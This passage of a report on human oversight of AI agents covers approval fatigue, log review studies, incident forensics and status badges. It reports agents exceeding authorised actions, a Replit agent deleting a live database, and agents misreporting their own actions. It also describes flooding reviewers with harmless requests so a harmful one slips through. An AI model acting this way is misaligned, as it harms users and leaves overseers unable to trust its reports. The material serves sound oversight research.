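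The way people reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the user had configured the software to approve actions automatically, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval request didn't show what the action would do. Six involved both.

Reading an approval request more carefully may not help if it leaves out important information. A developer who sees `python3 setup.py` may recognise it as a routine way to install software, but approving it permits whatever instructions the file contains, which the request doesn't list. In another example, Codex displayed a long command for changing one word in a file, with an option not to ask again about that type of command. Someone who chose that option to avoid reading similar commands would also permit other edits in future.

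These cases don't support the idea that inattentive users are the main cause. The model contributed to 168 cases, for example by pursuing the wrong goal, and the software around it contributed to 218. A case could have more than one cause. Automatic approval was also sometimes a response to badly designed protection. In 41 cases, a sandbox either blocked legitimate work or failed to protect files inside it. When a sandbox blocks ordinary work, the software often asks whether to run the command outside it, and repeated requests push users to turn the sandbox off.

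The figures can't show how likely an approval is to lead to damage, because people rarely publish reports about agents that did what they wanted, and nobody knows how many approvals the 290 cases came from. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all the reports and reviewed its results. Assigning categories also takes judgement, since a report may not make clear whether a better request would have changed the user's decision.

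### When more requests make people less safe

If attention falls as requests accumulate, asking about more actions could let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simple model. It calculates the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action when it is request number *ℓ*:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(*r*_min, 1 − *s* × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring, *s* is how quickly attention falls after that, and *r*_min is the lowest level it reaches. Turan sets *s* at 0.02 and *r*_min at 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request. The reviewer's chance of catching a problem then falls to 70% at the 40th request and 30% at the 60th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

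Suppose a larger company's invoice agent proposes 100 payments in a day, ten of them fraudulent. The company can send the finance manager all 100, or only those that software picks as most suspicious, and let the rest go out automatically. The table applies Turan's formula to this invented case, assuming the fraudulent payments are spread evenly through the requests.

| Requests to the manager | Frauds among them | Frauds she misses | Frauds paid without asking | Total frauds paid |
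|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |

When the manager gets ten requests, she catches every fraud she sees, but most frauds never reach her. She sees all of them if she gets 100 requests, but she is so tired that she misses nearly half. The middle policy lets the fewest frauds through.

Whether asking about fewer payments is safer depends on how well the software chooses them. If it picked 40 payments at random, they would include about four of the ten frauds, and the other six would go out unseen, which is worse than asking about everything. In this example, the selection has to include at least six of the ten frauds before asking less is safer. A company that cuts its requests without checking the software's choices could therefore let more fraud through.

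Turan ran a similar calculation on 125 coding-agent actions. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, sending every action to review let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. These rates are high partly because the set was chosen to include many hard cases and the screening system was weak.

Turan chose the model's formula and values, and no people reviewed the requests. The finding that asking less can be safer follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. The formula has no term for recovery, so it can't show whether a break would restore the manager's attention.

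Yan's experiment doesn't contradict the fatigue effect in Turan's model, even though the people who received the most requests blocked the most overreach. They received only 18 requests, too few to start tiring a reviewer with a capacity of 25. The experiment does cast doubt on the model's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything, because Yan's participants approved two in five overreach actions within a few minutes. Turan accepts that real people make mistakes even when fresh.

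The model also suggests that an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by adding many harmless actions, so that the harmful one arrives after the reviewer has stopped paying attention. In Turan's simulation, when a system asked for approval of 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When a system asked for approval of 26%, the success rate stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster could try this on the invoice company by sending dozens of ordinary invoices just above 500 euros before the false one.

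### Fewer requests, and which versions people have tried

People who want to keep approvals generally propose asking for them less often, and only for actions that matter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-tier version in which software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows actions on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The framework sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they are reversible. The invoice agent's card already divides its actions in roughly this way.

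Dividing actions too coarsely blocks safe work, while very fine divisions are tedious to maintain. The framework is a design pattern and doesn't include a test on people. Yan's model-screened group is a partial test, because software handled some actions and sent the riskier ones to a person. Those participants received 44% fewer requests than people who reviewed every action, and blocked slightly less overreach. The published comparisons don't show whether that small difference was more than chance. Screening saved effort, but there is no sign that people used the spare attention to make better decisions.

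A different approach is to let people give permission once, but within narrower limits. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called ConLeash for this. In ordinary software, clicking "always allow" for a file-search tool may let it search every folder. ConLeash offers several choices, such as this file only or the folder that contains it. It describes each tool call by four properties:

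*φ* = ⟨*l*_i, *l*_o, *τ*, *E*⟩

These are where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what effects the action has, such as reading or deleting. If the user has already allowed a boundary *φ*′, the system permits a new call without asking when

*φ* ⊑ *φ*′

which means that the call stays within the boundary in all four respects. Searching another file in an approved folder would pass. Searching the user's whole home directory would produce a new request.

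Sixteen people completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with a standard set of buttons. They chose a limited form of "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, and the unlimited form in 13.3% of decisions with the standard buttons. ConLeash allowed 41.9% of tool calls automatically because they fell within permissions the participants had already given. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

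These results make it plausible that Yan's participants chose "ask" so often because the categories were too broad. People may be more willing to commit when they can permit access to one folder instead of all files. The ConLeash participants also had a concrete action to judge, whereas Yan's had to imagine future cases. But the two studies used different tasks and people, and most of the ConLeash group used AI agents daily, so the comparison is only suggestive.

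The ConLeash figures also record which permissions people chose and which system they liked, not how well they refused harmful requests. Li and colleagues separately replayed 50 real work sessions and found 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. ConLeash detected 278 of them. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to detect dangerous actions and is not designed to track earlier permissions, stopped six. Detecting an action only helps if the person then makes a good decision about it. In Yan's experiment, the model detected every overreach action, and people still approved nearly half of them.

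The evidence for sandboxes is mostly about how much they reduce interruptions. Anthropic, for example, reports that sandboxing cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%. Salerno and colleagues found that 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Their willingness is sensible if the isolation works, but Wang and colleagues point out that automatic approval in a sandbox protects the user only if someone has set the sandbox's boundaries correctly. If a sandbox contains a company's only copy of its accounts, for example, an agent could still delete them.

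Plan approval gives the operator a better view of the whole task, but she may miss a mistake that appears only once the agent starts work. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm steps during a task rather than only at the end. This supports putting checks inside a task, where an early mistake is easier to correct. But this preference doesn't show that people catch more errors when they approve a plan.

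Software could also try to learn from past approvals. Yan suggests that if someone repeatedly approves messages to one person, the software could propose a rule allowing messages to that person. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from tiredness or deadlines, and should not count as evidence of a lasting preference. Yan's version is safer than one that changes permissions silently, because the user has to confirm the new rule. But a user who has stopped reading requests may also confirm the rule without reading it. The software could instead suggest new rules when the user isn't busy, and list the past cases each rule would have covered.

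People may not need to approve an action beforehand if it can be reversed. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. It still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because disclosing a password can't be undone. In 11 tasks with hidden damaging effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user, and agents succeeded as often as before. These results don't show how well a person would judge a long list of changes at the end.

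The invoice company could do something similar by holding payments until late afternoon and giving the finance manager one list to check. She could then compare the payments and more easily notice several invoices from the same unfamiliar account. The list would have to stay short, and the bank must not send any payment before she has finished.

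## What people catch when they watch an agent or read its log

Most of an agent's steps never produce an approval request. To check them, an operator has to watch the agent work or read its activity log afterwards. Both methods rely on a person being able to find an agent's errors from a full account of its steps. Three small Microsoft Research studies tested this ability in 2026, and people missed many errors in all of them.

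### Three studies of one agent's log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its interface lists the planned steps, describes each action, shows the browser live and keeps screenshots. Each of the paper's studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with such agents.

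In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The final result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect recipes, and ten of twelve to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

The aquarium errors were small but changed the answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and only two people noticed this assumption. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items when the cart contained only two, so reading the log more carefully wouldn't have helped.

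The second study compared three shorter accounts of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation version explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants had to judge whether the agent's answer was correct, and they could still open the full log.

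| Summary | Right judgments when the answer was wrong | Right judgments when the answer was correct | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Even with the specification, people misjudged about a third of the wrong answers. The ranking of the designs is uncertain because each design had its own three tasks, and the specification's may have been easier.

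For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant steps in the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using this interface for four and a copy of the old one for the other four.

| Outcome | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
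| Time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments overall | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* compares the difference between two averages with how much individual results vary:

*g* = *J* × (*M*_new − *M*_old) / *s*

Here *M* is each interface's average, *s* is the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical result lies from the average), and *J* is a small correction for small samples. The difference in time taken is −41 seconds, and the standard deviation is about 62 seconds. With a correction of 0.97, this gives −0.65, so the time fell by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

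With samples of only 12, chance can strongly affect the results. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, and the one for confidence only just excludes zero. When 12 people each try both versions, a standard test has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if its size is about 0.9 or larger. The study therefore can't rule out that the new interface affects accuracy.

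However, the published averages imply that people in this sample accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old one. People were also more confident about the errors they missed with the new interface. That could matter in practice, because a finance manager who might phone the supplier when unsure about a payment probably won't if they feel confident.

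### Why a full account can mislead

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get a step wrong. The invoice agent might open an invoice, look up the supplier, compare the account numbers and pay. A list of those steps would look the same if the agent had compared the numbers wrongly.

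Other participants trusted an answer because it came with evidence, such as highlighted screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the highlights and check marks by hand, following the agent's own account. If the log wrongly listed a requirement as met, the interface showed a green check mark beside that requirement. The researchers suspect these marks contributed to participants' false confidence. A company that generates summaries from its agent's log could easily have the same problem.

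Long logs also make the important steps hard to find. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled every step in 96 runs by web agents. The average run had about 12 steps, of which only three were needed to check the answer. The others included scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their system, also called HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the web pages the answer depends on. It then reopens each page with the agent's filters and search terms in place, so the user can check or change them.

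A shorter account is quicker to read but may omit the page with the mistake. HANSEL missed 14% of the relevant pages. In a test with 14 people, correct judgments of an answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with an ordinary list of links. Participants were right in 46 of 56 trials with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. As with the Microsoft interface, the gain in speed was clearer than any gain in accuracy.

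Even a complete log shows little about what an agent failed to do. One participant in the Microsoft studies could check whether particular facts were right but not whether the agent's search was complete. If the invoice agent never opened a supplier's credit note, the log would have no entry for it, and the finance manager would have to compare the log with the inbox to find it.

### Errors behind a passing check

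A larger experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), studied the attention of 36 people across six programming tasks that they completed with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke a requirement. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

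People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 79% of the missed cases with a valid rating, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether they had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish caught defects from missed ones.

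A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Knowledge of the work also mattered. Beginners in Python caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. For someone supervising an invoice agent, understanding invoices is probably more important than understanding agents.

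### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

People in these studies checked an agent's finished work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people instead watched an agent work on web pages with "dark patterns", designs that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make. Examples include a pre-ticked consent box and a false claim that time is running out.

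Each of the 22 participants completed 16 tasks, each with a different dark pattern. They did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on the other eight. The researchers used recordings of the agent to keep its behaviour constant. Participants approved the agent's actions by letting the recording play and rejected them by skipping it. The researchers didn't mention dark patterns beforehand.

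When people supervised the agent, they avoided ten of the 16 patterns more often and two slightly less often. Nobody fell for the other four in either condition. Tang and colleagues describe this as an improvement in 14 tasks, but that count seems to include the four ties.

The agent accounts for part of this result. In an earlier phase without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five, so those five are the best guide to what the person contributed.

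| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Consent box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration presented as compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so the drop for registration could be due to chance. The study also can't show how much supervision adds to what the agent would have done by itself, because it compared supervision with people working alone.

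Participants often avoided a manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. In a real job, this caution would also interrupt some legitimate work.

Supervision also had drawbacks. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose and missed manipulative claims about the others. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the web page, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Some also felt they had lost control when the agent picked among several reasonable options without asking.

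### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

People who already miss this much in an hour might do worse after a year of overseeing agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents gradually damages the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper reports no new experiment, and its premises rest on very different kinds of evidence.

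The paper begins with the premise that agents demand more attention than people can give. A user has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's plan, tools and actions, which often appear faster than anyone can read them. Much of the evidence comes directly from research on agents. The paper cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The silent-defect experiment found much the same problem under controlled conditions.

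The argument also relies on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Researchers have studied this for decades, mostly with decision aids that give advice. The Microsoft results are consistent with automation bias, but participants may also have accepted wrong answers because the tasks were hard and they had about five minutes for each.

Another premise comes from research on older automation, which found that people who monitor a system passively tend to lose situation awareness, meaning they notice and understand less of what is going on around the task. They are then less able to step in when the system fails. The dark-pattern experiment provides some direct evidence for agents, since participants looked mainly at whatever the agent was doing. But the experiment lasted about an hour and relied partly on what people remembered noticing.

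The central premise is that people lose skills they don't practise. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that as a system takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice but must still handle the rare cases that the system can't. She called this an irony of automation. If the invoice agent handled every invoice for two years, the finance manager might no longer recognise a suspicious one.

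The premise that overseeing agents erodes people's skills is plausible, but it has the least direct support. For AI, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of skill loss and an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay differs from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure skill. The paper describes no study that tested people's skills before and after months of overseeing agents.

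Finally, the paper describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever is easy to read, the agents could learn to produce confident, simple summaries that discourage scrutiny. The paper cites research showing that chatbot users tend to prefer agreeable answers, but it offers no evidence that the full loop has occurred with agents.

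The paper also answers three opposing views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. But the silent-defect experiment gives some support to the view that people will adapt. People fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their code had done. Practice or feedback may have helped, though their confidence matched their results no better than before.

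Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no interface can prevent fatigue over a long day. The third Microsoft study fits their point about misplaced trust fairly well.

The remaining objection is that better-aligned agents won't need close supervision. The reply is that such agents would require advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences could reward agents for pleasing inattentive people.

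Their remedies include having people record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, planting known errors to test reviewers, and rotating staff between tasks. They also recommend regular practice without AI, so the finance manager might process one batch of invoices by hand each month. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and users may dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less.

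### Finding the cause afterwards

Unlike the people in these experiments, an investigator who opens a log after an incident already knows that something went wrong and can spend days reading the log. But the investigator has to explain the error as well as find it. The experiments therefore don't show how well investigators would do, and studies of investigators working with agent logs are hard to find.

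Most of the published work concerns what investigators need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available on request. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains how investigators' conclusions are limited by whether they can examine the model itself, only its logs, or only its inputs and outputs. A supplier's investigator who could see only the invoice and the payment could show that the amounts differed, but probably not where the agent went wrong.

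The visible mistake may also come well after its cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed failed runs and found that the step a person picks as decisive often comes later than the point where the wrong belief entered the agent's plan or notes. In 44 runs an agent had checked something incorrectly, and an investigator who stopped there would have missed the original fault. That fault was a wrong decision in 16 runs, an invented fact in 16, a faulty handover between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a bad task description in two.

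The same study found that 72% of failed runs contained earlier evidence that contradicted the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. An investigator who knows the outcome can search for such evidence, but an operator might not have noticed it in time.

A log can suggest a cause, and a controlled rerun can then test it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, did this for public incidents without access to the companies' logs. Their system, ROGUE-AI, builds two offline copies of the situation that differ only in the suspected cause, and runs agents in both many times. It estimates the effect of the cause as

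*τ* = Pr(harm with the cause) − Pr(harm without it)

In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work shared that database with the live site. When the researchers recreated this setup, current models deleted the live records in about half the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the records survived in all 15 sessions.

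ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 such reconstructions. This shows that a suspected cause can produce the harm in agents built on current models, but it can't prove what happened in the original incident, when the model and instructions may have been different.

Investigators should also check the incident report before they test it. Of the 253 incident records the researchers collected, 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Another two conflicted with their sources. In one, the headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster had investigated and blamed human error.

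## What a runtime badge shows and whether people notice it

A badge is quicker to read than a log or an approval request, so it may be all the finance manager sees of the invoice agent for most of the day. But a green mark beside the agent's name could mean several things.

| What the badge shows | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent is acting here | "AI agent" beside a message | What the agent is doing |
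| The agent's activity | Running, waiting, blocked or failed | Whether the work is correct |
| The agent's present mode or authority | "Manual mode on" | Exceptions to the mode |
| A check the agent has passed | "Verified" or "healthy" | What has changed since the check |

The word "badge" can also mean a label that lists an agent's capabilities, as it does in Cloudscape Design System's *Agent management* (2026), part of Amazon's guidance for software designers. There, the agent's current status is a separate item.

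### Badges in current products

Slack's *Governance and trust* tells developers who build agents for the workplace messaging service to make an agent "clearly distinguishable from a human at all times". Otherwise users lose trust and auditors have trouble working out who did what. The finance manager would probably read "please approve this today" differently if she knew it came from the invoice agent and not a colleague.

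Windows 11 uses taskbar badges to show an agent's activity. Microsoft's *Windows.UI.Shell.Tasks namespace* defines five states for a long-running task: running, completed, needs attention, paused and error. Windows Latest's *AI Agents are coming to Windows 11 taskbar* (2025) describes a yellow exclamation mark for an agent that needs input or consent, and a green tick for a finished task. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7522* (2025) reports that the company had begun testing the display with its own Researcher agent, whose progress appears when the user points at its icon. According to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11*, by April 2026 the feature was open to other companies' agents, but was optional and off by default.

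In this system, Microsoft uses "paused" for a task that can resume without the user and "needs attention" for one that can't. An operator could easily misread "paused" to mean that the agent will stay stopped until a person restarts it.

Claude Code's status bar has a badge that shows whether the agent is in manual, accept edits, plan, auto, don't ask or bypass permissions mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Some of these names need explaining. Anthropic says that "don't ask" mode never prompts the user, so it refuses calls to any tool for which an organisation requires approval, even though the name sounds permissive.

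The closest specifications for a badge that reports checks are still proposals. *Agent Health State* (Xiao Liang, 2026) proposes a signal for whether an agent has been responding properly, and mentions a separate draft by Krausz on whether an agent is who it claims to be. Zhou's certificate, which ties an agent to an exact list of tools, could also supply such a badge.

### Where the signal comes from

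Two badges can look identical but get their information from different places. In Windows, the app that runs the agent sets the state by calling the UpdateState function. Microsoft doesn't describe any step where Windows checks that state against what the agent is doing. Slack gives developers more freedom, since an app can send any text as its status. Slack's own examples include "is searching company knowledge..." and "spinning the digital hamster wheel...". From the second, a user can learn only that the app is still working.

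The model's own account of its actions is probably the weakest source for a badge. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that put a medium latte in a shopping cart but wrote in its reasoning that it had added a large one. If the invoice agent's badge repeated the model's text, it could show "paying 480 euros" while the agent was paying 840.

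Claude Code's mode badge has a firmer basis, because it shows one of the settings the software uses to decide whether to approve a tool call. But Anthropic explains that users can also add rules that allow or block particular tools, and that blocking rules apply in every mode. An agent with "bypass permissions on" may therefore have less authority than the badge suggests.

An agent can also have more permission than "manual mode on" suggests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. With such a rule in place, someone who glanced at the status bar would expect far more approval requests than the agent would make.

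An enforcement point can show what the invoice agent may do and which payments are waiting for the finance manager. It can't distinguish a slow agent from a crashed one, since neither sends it anything to check. A crashed agent can't report its own crash, so another program has to detect that its reports have stopped. In Xtrape's *Health Reporting*, documentation for a small software project, an agent reports itself as up, degraded, down or unknown. The server combines this status with the age of the last report and can label the agent "stale" or "offline" when reports stop arriving.

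LimeCloud's *Runtime status surface*, a proposed list of 13 agent states, recommends tying each status to a real event, such as the software accepting a request or receiving the first reply from the model. Grella (2026), in *The Signal Rail*, follows a similar rule in a one-line status display for agents that run in a text terminal. The display shows a percentage only if the underlying software measures progress. Grella also left the "warning" state out of a working voice agent because that agent had no genuine source of warnings.

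### The agent health draft

Xiao Liang's draft specification is useful here because it gives exact thresholds. An agent would publish a small file at a fixed web address, and any program could read the basic version without logging in. The file has three groups of fields, along with a version number, the agent's identifier, the time of calculation and room for extensions.

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
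| Health | Status; when the agent was last healthy; seconds since its last restart |
| Calibration | Share of requests with a valid response; share with an error; typical and slowest response times; length of the measurement period; number of requests measured |
| Decay | Whether the valid share is stable, declining or improving; days since the model changed; date of the last change to the agent's declared capabilities |

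The status depends mainly on *R*, the share of requests in the measurement period that got a valid response:

- **Healthy:** *R* is at least 0.95.
- **Degraded:** *R* is at least 0.50 but below 0.95, or the slowest 1% of responses take more than three times as long as the agent's declared baseline.
- **Unhealthy:** *R* is below 0.50, or most requests produce errors.
- **Unknown:** nobody monitors the agent, or there were fewer than ten requests.

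The draft recommends measuring over 24 hours, which makes the status slow to change. Suppose requests arrive evenly through the day and the agent answers all of them until noon, when it breaks and every later request fails at once. After *t* hours,

*R* = (24 − *t*) / 24

*R* stays at or above 0.95 for the first 1.2 hours, so the agent would remain "healthy" until 13:12. *R* wouldn't fall below 0.50 until midnight. The status could change earlier if the software applied the "most requests" test only to recent requests, but the draft doesn't specify a period for that test.

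If a company shortened the measurement period to the minimum of five minutes, the same fault would show after 15 seconds. But an agent that gets one request every six minutes would never reach ten requests in that time, so its status would always be "unknown". This may well happen to the invoice agent, because invoices arrive irregularly.

To show why such a signal is needed, Liang reports monitoring 181,666 agents with public web addresses for 30 days. Only 2,201 (1.2%) gave valid responses. The draft acknowledges that many of the others may have been old marketplace links, and the monitoring covered no agents on private networks. The figure is better evidence that agent directories are out of date than that working agents often break.

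The draft is one person's proposal, dated 7 June 2026. No IETF group has adopted it, and it expires on 7 December 2026 unless someone updates it.

### How many actions fit into the delay

If an agent takes *a* actions a second and its badge refreshes every *d* seconds, the number of actions that can pass under an outdated badge is up to

*N* = *a* × *d*

An agent that takes two actions a second can take up to 60 actions before a badge that refreshes every 30 seconds shows a change in its state. If the change happens at a random moment, the average is 30. Xiao Liang's draft allows much longer delays. It recommends that agents store a status for at least a minute before recalculating it, and that other programs check it no more than once every five minutes. A status could then be six minutes old, and the agent could have taken 720 actions in that time, before counting the effect of the 24-hour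 average.

The time between the operator's checks adds to the delay. If the finance manager looks at the badge every ten minutes, an agent at this speed could take 1,200 actions between checks, and refreshing the badge more often would make little difference.

Suppose the invoice agent starts paying false invoices of 490 euros at a rate of two a second. It would make ten payments in five seconds, and the 5,000-euro daily limit would then block the eleventh until the finance manager approved it, whatever the badge showed. She couldn't have reacted to the badge in time, so at this speed her protection comes from the enforcement point.

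Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitoring that stops an agent or refers the problem to a person. It considers this most necessary when the stakes are high or the action can't be reversed, as with a payment, and warns that badly adjusted monitoring may overwhelm operators or miss serious failures. A badge is still useful after the software stops an agent, because the manager needs to know that it has stopped and why.

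A company can shorten the technical part of the delay by having the enforcement point send an update whenever the state changes. The badge should also show how old its information is, because otherwise "running" looks the same whether the last update came two seconds or two hours ago.

### When an accurate badge misleads

Suppose a supplier sends the same 480-euro invoice twice under different numbers, and the invoice agent pays both. The agent is running, it has authority for each payment, and its responses contain no errors. Every badge could correctly be green even though the company has lost 480 euros.

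Descriptions of badges sometimes blur this difference. Windows Latest writes that the green tick confirms the agent has done the task successfully, but Microsoft's specification says only "Task completed." The health draft has a similar gap. Xiao Liang objects that checking whether a server is running would miss an agent that invents its answers. But the draft's own measure counts any response that isn't an error, so it would also miss an invented answer that is well formed. The draft does warn against treating "healthy" as proof that an agent is trustworthy, partly because a compromised agent could report good health.

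People treat a passing result as stronger evidence than it is. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who took test results as a guarantee of correct code. For the invoice agent, "payment sent" would be safer than a green tick, because it doesn't suggest that anyone has checked the invoice.

A missing badge is harder to interpret than a green one, because it could mean that there is no agent, that the agent has crashed, or that it is working without a badge. In Windows, an app can remove a task from the taskbar without changing the task's state, so an agent could keep working without appearing there. In Grella's voice agent, the "needs input" display returns to "idle" after about 15 seconds without an answer. This timeout makes sense in a conversation, but on the finance manager's screen it would hide any payment request that arrived while the manager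 was at lunch.

The health draft treats a failed status request as "unknown" and suggests carrying on as usual while watching for errors. This carries little risk for a program fetching a weather forecast. For payments, the company would probably prefer the enforcement point to hold everything until the signal returns. The display could also distinguish an inactive agent from a lost connection. Grella draws an idle agent as an unbroken line and uses gaps only for faults.

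A badge can also mislead when an agent delegates to sub-agents. If the invoice agent hands three payments to three sub-agents and waits for them, a badge that covers only the parent agent would show "waiting" while money leaves the account. Grella's display covers one agent and does not specify how to show several.

Showing only the most urgent state among all the agents wouldn't solve this either. Grella's order of priority puts errors first and requests for input above ongoing actions. If one sub-agent needed approval, a combined badge using that order would read "needs input" and hide the two that were still paying. A count such as "1 needs approval, 2 paying" would show both states and take little more space.

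A badge can also keep showing that an agent passed a check after the facts behind it have changed. If IT adds a tool after the agent's certificate is issued, the badge may still say "verified" unless software compares the tool list again, as Zhou's scheme does. The health draft probably wouldn't reveal the change, because it has a field for the model's age but none for tools, and a new tool might not cause any errors.

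A display for the invoice agent could handle most of these cases by labeling what it shows and taking each part from a suitable source.

| Part | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Invoice agent (AI) | The agent's own login |
| Activity | 1 payment needs approval, 2 in progress | The enforcement point, for the agent and all its sub-agents |
| Authority | Up to 500 euros per invoice; 1,900 of 5,000 euros left today | The enforcement point's rules and running total |
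| Check | Tool list matched the certificate at 14:05 | The program that compares the two |
| Age | Updated 2 seconds ago | The clock on the manager's computer |

The age has to come from the manager's own computer, so that it keeps counting when updates stop.

### Whether people notice

No known study isolates the effect of a status badge on people who oversee AI agents. In the closest study, by Liang and colleagues, 14 employees of a technology company each spent half an hour designing an agent for a coffee chain's website and watching it run. Seven lost track of whether the agent was running, had hit an error, had stopped or was waiting for them, even though they were paying close attention.

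Many participants also missed actions that the agent took quickly. One, who had turned off previews of the agent's next steps, didn't notice it adding four croissants to the cart. Another expected one item at checkout and found four. Participants had to follow both the web page and the agent's messages, and seven paused the agent to keep up.

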